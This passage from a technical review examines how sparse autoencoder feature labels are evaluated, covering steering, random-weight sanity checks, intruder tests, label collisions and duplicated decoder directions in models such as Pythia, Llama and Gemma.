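In these formulas, w_i is the row of encoder weights for feature i, and e_t is the vector that represents token t at the model's input. The decoder direction is d_i, and u_t is the vector the model uses to calculate how likely t is to come next. The norm function rescales the direction the way the model's final layer does. A high input score suggests that the token activates the feature, and a high output score suggests that the feature makes the token more likely.

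Liu and Deng look for features whose ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning, and whose scores are much higher for a few tokens than for the rest. By output score, about a quarter of features in an average layer of Gemma 2 meet these criteria. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none do in the early layers, but more than half do in the last one. By input score, many Llama features meet the criteria in the early layers, but almost none do after the first third of the model. Depending on its layer, a Llama feature can therefore have a clear input meaning without a clear output meaning, or the reverse.

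These shares depend partly on the cut-offs, each of which the team set at the median of one layer. Features that promote variants of one word also meet the spelling criterion more easily, so the feature that promotes the names of holiday destinations might not qualify. A feature that fails the criteria may still have a clear meaning in longer contexts.

To check the output scores, Liu and Deng set 100 qualifying features per layer to zero, each on the text that activates it most strongly. They compared each effect with that of removing a feature of matched size that didn't meet the criteria. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the qualifying feature had the larger effect on its top token. The median change in that token's logit, the score the model converts into a probability, was between 0.8 and 7.1 for qualifying features and no more than 0.13 for the others. This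 is good evidence that the weights can predict a feature's effect on the output when the feature is strongly active.

### Strong interventions and weak activations

Setting a feature to zero removes only what it was already contributing. Steering can push a feature far beyond its usual range, and the results can change abruptly with strength. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the beginning of a sentence about a favourite drink and steered it with a feature labelled as being about coffee and health. With a coefficient of 5, the model named coffee. With 6 and 8, it named tea first, and at 8 the grammar of its output began to break down. Steering with a tennis feature changed the favourite sport named in the output from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. The team used one fixed random seed, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

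Steering can work perfectly and still support a label that fits few of the feature's activations. Suppose the invented feature's decoder direction is the same as its encoder direction, 0.95a + 0.31b. Amplifying the feature adds about three times as much of a as of b, so the model would probably write about A. A tester would take this as support for the label "A", although 91% of the activating tokens contain B.

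Weak activations add the same mixture in smaller amounts. On an average B token, where the activation is 0.86, the feature adds about 0.82 of a and 0.27 of b. The effect of such a small addition depends on the other activity at that token and on how later layers respond, so we can't find it by scaling down the result of strong steering. Ronge and colleagues also cite a comparison by Templeton and colleagues in which a feature's activation predicted the effect of removing the feature much less accurately than an estimate that took the output into account.

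A more direct test would use new texts modelled on examples from the lowest activation deciles. If these texts also activated the feature, its weak activations would have a recognisable trigger. Removing only those activations would then show whether they also have a function. The studies above mostly start from strongly activating examples, so this test still needs to be done.

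## Checking the scores themselves

A label can predict a feature's activations very well even if the feature reflects nothing that the subject model learned. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "trainers". The label "the word 'trainers'" will score almost perfectly in detection and fuzzing, at every activation strength. But a model with random weights could have the same feature, because the word is already in the input.

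Researchers can check the scores by replacing part of the system with random numbers and scoring the labels again. If the scores stay high, they are not evidence that training that part gave the features their meaning.

### Subject models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the subject model. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

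| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training |
| Control | The starting vector of every token, drawn afresh each time the token occurs (the weights are trained) |

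The three versions with random weights still give a token the same starting vector wherever it occurs. The control gives it a different vector each time, so the control's features can hardly depend on the text.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features per autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained version and the three versions with random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained version narrowed as the models grew. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text didn't change the pattern in the two models where the team tried it.

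The team's explanation is that many features of the random models respond to a single token. To measure this, they calculated how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens in its top examples:

```
H = − Σ p_t log₂ p_t
```

Here p_t is the share of the activation that falls on token t. A feature active only on "trainers" has an H of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an H of 3. H rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones.

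The "trainers" feature is a real example from layer 12 of the largest model before training. Its published top examples mention tennis trainers, devices for practising tasks, and Asics shoes, so it evidently responds to the token regardless of meaning. In the random models, features that were active on many different tokens tended to score badly. The trained model had some features of this kind that scored well, and these are better evidence of learning than a high average score. H is only a rough guide because it is calculated from the top examples, so a feature that is strongly active on one token and weakly active on many others would look like a single-token feature.

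Random weights can preserve features because of how matrices work. Suppose that an activation vector x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

```
Wx = (WD) z
```

The directions have changed, but z has not, so an autoencoder can still recover z. Real layers also include non-linear operations, but in small experiments, random networks with non-linear layers preserved this structure too and sometimes seemed to increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

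The fuzzing scores may still be right. "The word 'trainers'", for example, is a correct label for a feature of a random model. But a high average score does not prove that the features come from learned computation. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture more from trained models than from random ones. Their results come from a single family of models and one explainer.

*Towards Monosemanticity* reached a different result. Heap and colleagues report that its automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. This fits their own finding that the gap in scores is larger for small models, although the two studies also used different autoencoders and scoring methods.

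### Autoencoders with random parts

Paulo and colleagues left the subject model unchanged and tested a random autoencoder. The labels for its features scored 0.55 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection, compared with 0.51 for random labels and about 0.75 in their standard set-up. Training the autoencoder therefore raises these scores substantially.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made only part of the autoencoder random and trained the rest. They tried three versions:

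- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction d_i.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which texts activate a feature most, and training sets only the threshold and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini wrote each feature's label from up to 15 of its top examples. To score the label, it then used it to judge which of 100 texts activated the feature, where 50 did so at varying strengths and 50 didn't. Across 200 features of Gemma 2 2B, accuracy averaged 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, each from a single training run. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

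The soft-frozen result sounds more damaging than it is. A decoder direction in that version can be as different from its random starting point r as

```
d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u
```

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can therefore turn d by up to 37 degrees and give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any concept. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Also, a label score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version trains its encoder freely. A score of 0.88 therefore doesn't show that random features receive good labels.

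Label scores were much lower with the frozen encoder, which is a stricter test. Still, 30% is a lot for features whose activation patterns nobody trained. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly found that the top examples for random directions in BERT had patterns as clear as those for neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared the autoencoders on three measures that don't use labels. Probing tests how well a single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, with 0.5 as chance. Editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others intact. These are the averages over three training runs on layer 12:

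| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's own significance tests, which covered several layers, models and designs, the trained autoencoder was significantly better than the random versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. These results give less support to the paper's description of the random versions as matching the trained one. The narrow gaps in probing and editing are the more useful finding, because they make it hard to distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one on those measures.

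Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true features either. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on synthetic data built from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

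The four controls randomise different things, so their results don't conflict:

| Study | Subject model | Autoencoder | Label scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Random, one layer | Trained | Clearly lower than for the trained model |
| Heap and colleagues | Random, up to 6.9 billion parameters | Trained | Often similar to the trained model |
| Paulo and colleagues | Trained | Random | Near chance |
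| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Partly random | Nearly equal with a soft-frozen decoder, much lower with a frozen encoder |

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction. A random subject model shows how much of a score could come from the text and the model's architecture, while a random autoencoder shows how much could come from picking directions by chance.

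### Finding the example that doesn't belong

A feature with a clear pattern can still get a poor label score, because the explainer may have missed the pattern. An intruder test avoids this problem because it needs no label. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses a version in which a judge sees five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature and come from the same activation decile. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The active tokens in the four texts are highlighted, and the intruder has about the same number of highlights on random tokens. The judge has to pick the intruder, so a random guess is right 20% of the time.

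The two authors judged 105 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, without knowing which decile the examples came from. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. The scores for individual features are imprecise because each had only 10 to 20 human tests. With 15 tests, a score of 64% has a standard error of about 12 points.

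The language models' scores largely matched the authors' scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. The two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 on 40 features that both judged, though each feature had only three to five tests. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was only 27%. People mostly scored higher than the models, which suggests that the models weren't relying on patterns that people can't see.

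The human scores also provide an independent check on label scores. They had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores and 0.75 with a language model's intruder scores, but only 0.48 with detection scores. This may be because fuzzing and the intruder test both mark tokens and detection doesn't.

Because all four activating texts come from one decile, the test directly measures how coherent a feature is at each activation strength. Accuracy was up to 20 points higher in the top decile than in the lowest, but it stayed well above chance in every decile. Accuracy for the most interpretable features stayed above 75% even in the lowest deciles, so weak activations are not noise for at least those features.

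A feature can be coherent within each decile and still change meaning between them. The invented feature from earlier, which is strongly active on concept A and weakly active on concept B, is an example. Its lowest nine deciles are almost entirely B, and most of its top decile is A. A judge who recognises both concepts would find the intruder about 97% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a second test, in which the intruder also activates the feature but comes from a different decile. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B judged 3,700 features this way. It was right 51% of the time when four texts came from the highest decile and the intruder came from the lowest. When the four texts came from the lowest decile and the intruder came from the highest, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

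The second figure is below chance, which suggests that the weak examples tend to be scattered around the feature's main concept, so that the strongest example looks the most typical of the five. That would fit graded meaning better than a second, unrelated concept. For the invented feature, a text from the top decile would be about A 84% of the time and would stand out clearly from four texts about B. If most features had two unrelated concepts like this, accuracy would be high in both directions. An average over thousands of features could still hide a minority with two separate meanings.

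An embedding model can perform a version of the test with less compute by measuring whether an activating text is more similar to other activating texts than to inactive ones. After Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter model for this task, its scores correlated at 0.78 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.42 without fine-tuning.

Intruder tests share a weakness with fuzzing. If a feature is active on a single token, the judge only has to notice that four texts have the same highlighted word. The "trainers" feature of the untrained Pythia model would pass easily. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this kind of shortcut using features from a model that predicts protein structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 tests, while a simple rule that compared only the highlighted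 amino acids found it in 36.3%. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude as the judge, 16 also passed with the rule. Claude was prompted to start from the amino acids, which may have encouraged the shortcut. The study also excluded activations below 60% of a feature's maximum.

Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders with the same amino acids as the other examples. With text, the equivalent would be an intruder that contains the same word in a context where the feature is inactive. They also found that the judge needs enough tokens to reason. On 20 features with a known pattern, Claude's accuracy rose from 17% to 97% when they raised the limit on its answer from 16 tokens to 512.

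### One label for many features

Detection and fuzzing scores depend on three things:

```
score of feature f = S( label of f, activations of f, test texts )
```

This formula doesn't take other features into account, so a label can score highly even if it doesn't distinguish its feature from another one. Suppose one feature is active on plural nouns in algebra and another on plural nouns in biology, and both are labelled "plural nouns". In fuzzing, the scorer accepts every correctly marked token for both features. If 5% of the wrongly marked tokens happen to be plural nouns, both labels score 97.5%. Sampling all ten deciles doesn't change this, because the weaker examples are also plural nouns.

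*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) uses the term "descriptive collision" for different features sharing a label, and measures it in 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. People had labelled these features for an earlier project on circuits, using only 235 different labels. Of the 722 features, 593 (82%) shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The paper's separate counts for the two models add up to 747 rather than 722, and it mentions only one duplicate.

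McCann also calculated how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to:

```
information = log₂ N − Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a
```

N is the number of features, and n_a is the number that share label a. If every label were unique, the second term would be zero and a label would carry log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits. The actual labels carry 6.65 bits, which is 2.85 fewer, so a typical label still leaves about seven candidate features.

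The rate of 82% probably doesn't apply to dictionaries in general. The most common labels mostly concern whether nouns and verbs are singular or plural, so the features come from a narrow area. Many of the features also come from different layers, so a user who knows the layer has fewer candidates. The labels average only three words, and some annotators' notes contain distinctions the labels leave out, such as "algebra contexts". McCann expects labels written by language models to collide even more often but did not test this. Counting identical labels would also miss collisions between paraphrases, which are likely when a model writes each label separately.

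The paper's proof that detection can't reveal collisions assumes that the two features are active on exactly the same test texts. When they aren't, well-chosen inactive examples can reveal the collision. McCann's proposed discrimination score uses such examples. For each feature f, the tester picks several other features that are often active on the same texts. For each of these features, g, the tester collects texts that activate f but not g, and texts that activate g but not f. The score is how often the scorer, reading only f's label, gives the first kind of text a higher probability of activating f than the second. The label "plural nouns" would score about 50% when f and g are the algebra and biology features.

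McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as detection, with eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each. The paper doesn't report any results from it. Delisle and Tan's harder inactive examples use nearly the same idea, and labels written by language models scored lower on them than on random inactive examples.

McCann's easier suggestion is to divide a detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101, even though that count includes features in different models that nobody would confuse. Slightly rewording the label would avoid the penalty.

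### Dominant features and duplicated directions

Averages over a dictionary can hide a different problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that features should work as a set of "atomic interpretable units". By this they mean that each feature stands for one concept, no two features duplicate each other, the set covers all the concepts that matter, no feature is unused, and only a few are active at once. They tested more than 600 autoencoders and paid particular attention to the features that account for most of the activity. A feature's dominance on an input x is its share of the total activation:

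```
dominance of feature i = f_i(x) / Σ_j f_j(x)
```

Zhang and Wang average this over inputs and split the features into four groups. For each feature, a language model reads the label and ranks three texts with low, medium and high activation. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. An average over all features would be about 63.5% and would not show this difference.

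The gap is small but appeared in 65% of the autoencoders. It was largest for a variant of TopK, at 5.9 points, and absent for JumpReLU. It persisted when the team asked for longer labels, compared features that are active equally often, or changed the explainer and the judge.

Zhang and Wang take the lower scores as a sign that dominant features are more polysemantic, but there are other possible reasons. The explainer saw only examples with high activations, so its labels may fit texts with low and medium activations less well. How strongly a feature activates can also depend on things a short label can't express. Better evidence for polysemanticity comes from 210 autoencoders trained on synthetic data with known concepts, where the activations of dominant features were less often confined to a single concept.

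The ranking test detects errors that yes-or-no tests miss. For 80 synthetic features, the team compared a correct description with one that swapped the contexts for high and medium activation. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80, while detection- and fuzzing-style tests did so for at most 22. Both descriptions predict activity on the same texts, so sampling more of the activation range would not have helped the yes-or-no tests.

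Scoring each feature separately cannot show whether two features duplicate each other. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per feature as the average active feature.

Two features of Pythia 160M show how this can go unnoticed. One is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the team's sample they were active 316 and 57 times, and only 7 times together, but their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. When the team added each direction to the model's activity in 18 prompts where neither feature was active, both raised the score of the next token "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. Accurate labels for the two features would have little in common, so someone who read only the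 labels would expect different effects, even though both labels could score well at every activation strength.

Zhang and Wang call this sharding, because a single direction is divided among features that respond to different contexts. It differs from absorption, where one feature takes over part of another's role. Across a larger set of pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% were active in largely separate places, as in this example. In another 15.3%, one feature was active mostly in places where the other was also active. A researcher therefore has to compare where two features are active, as well as their directions, to tell which kind of overlap they have.
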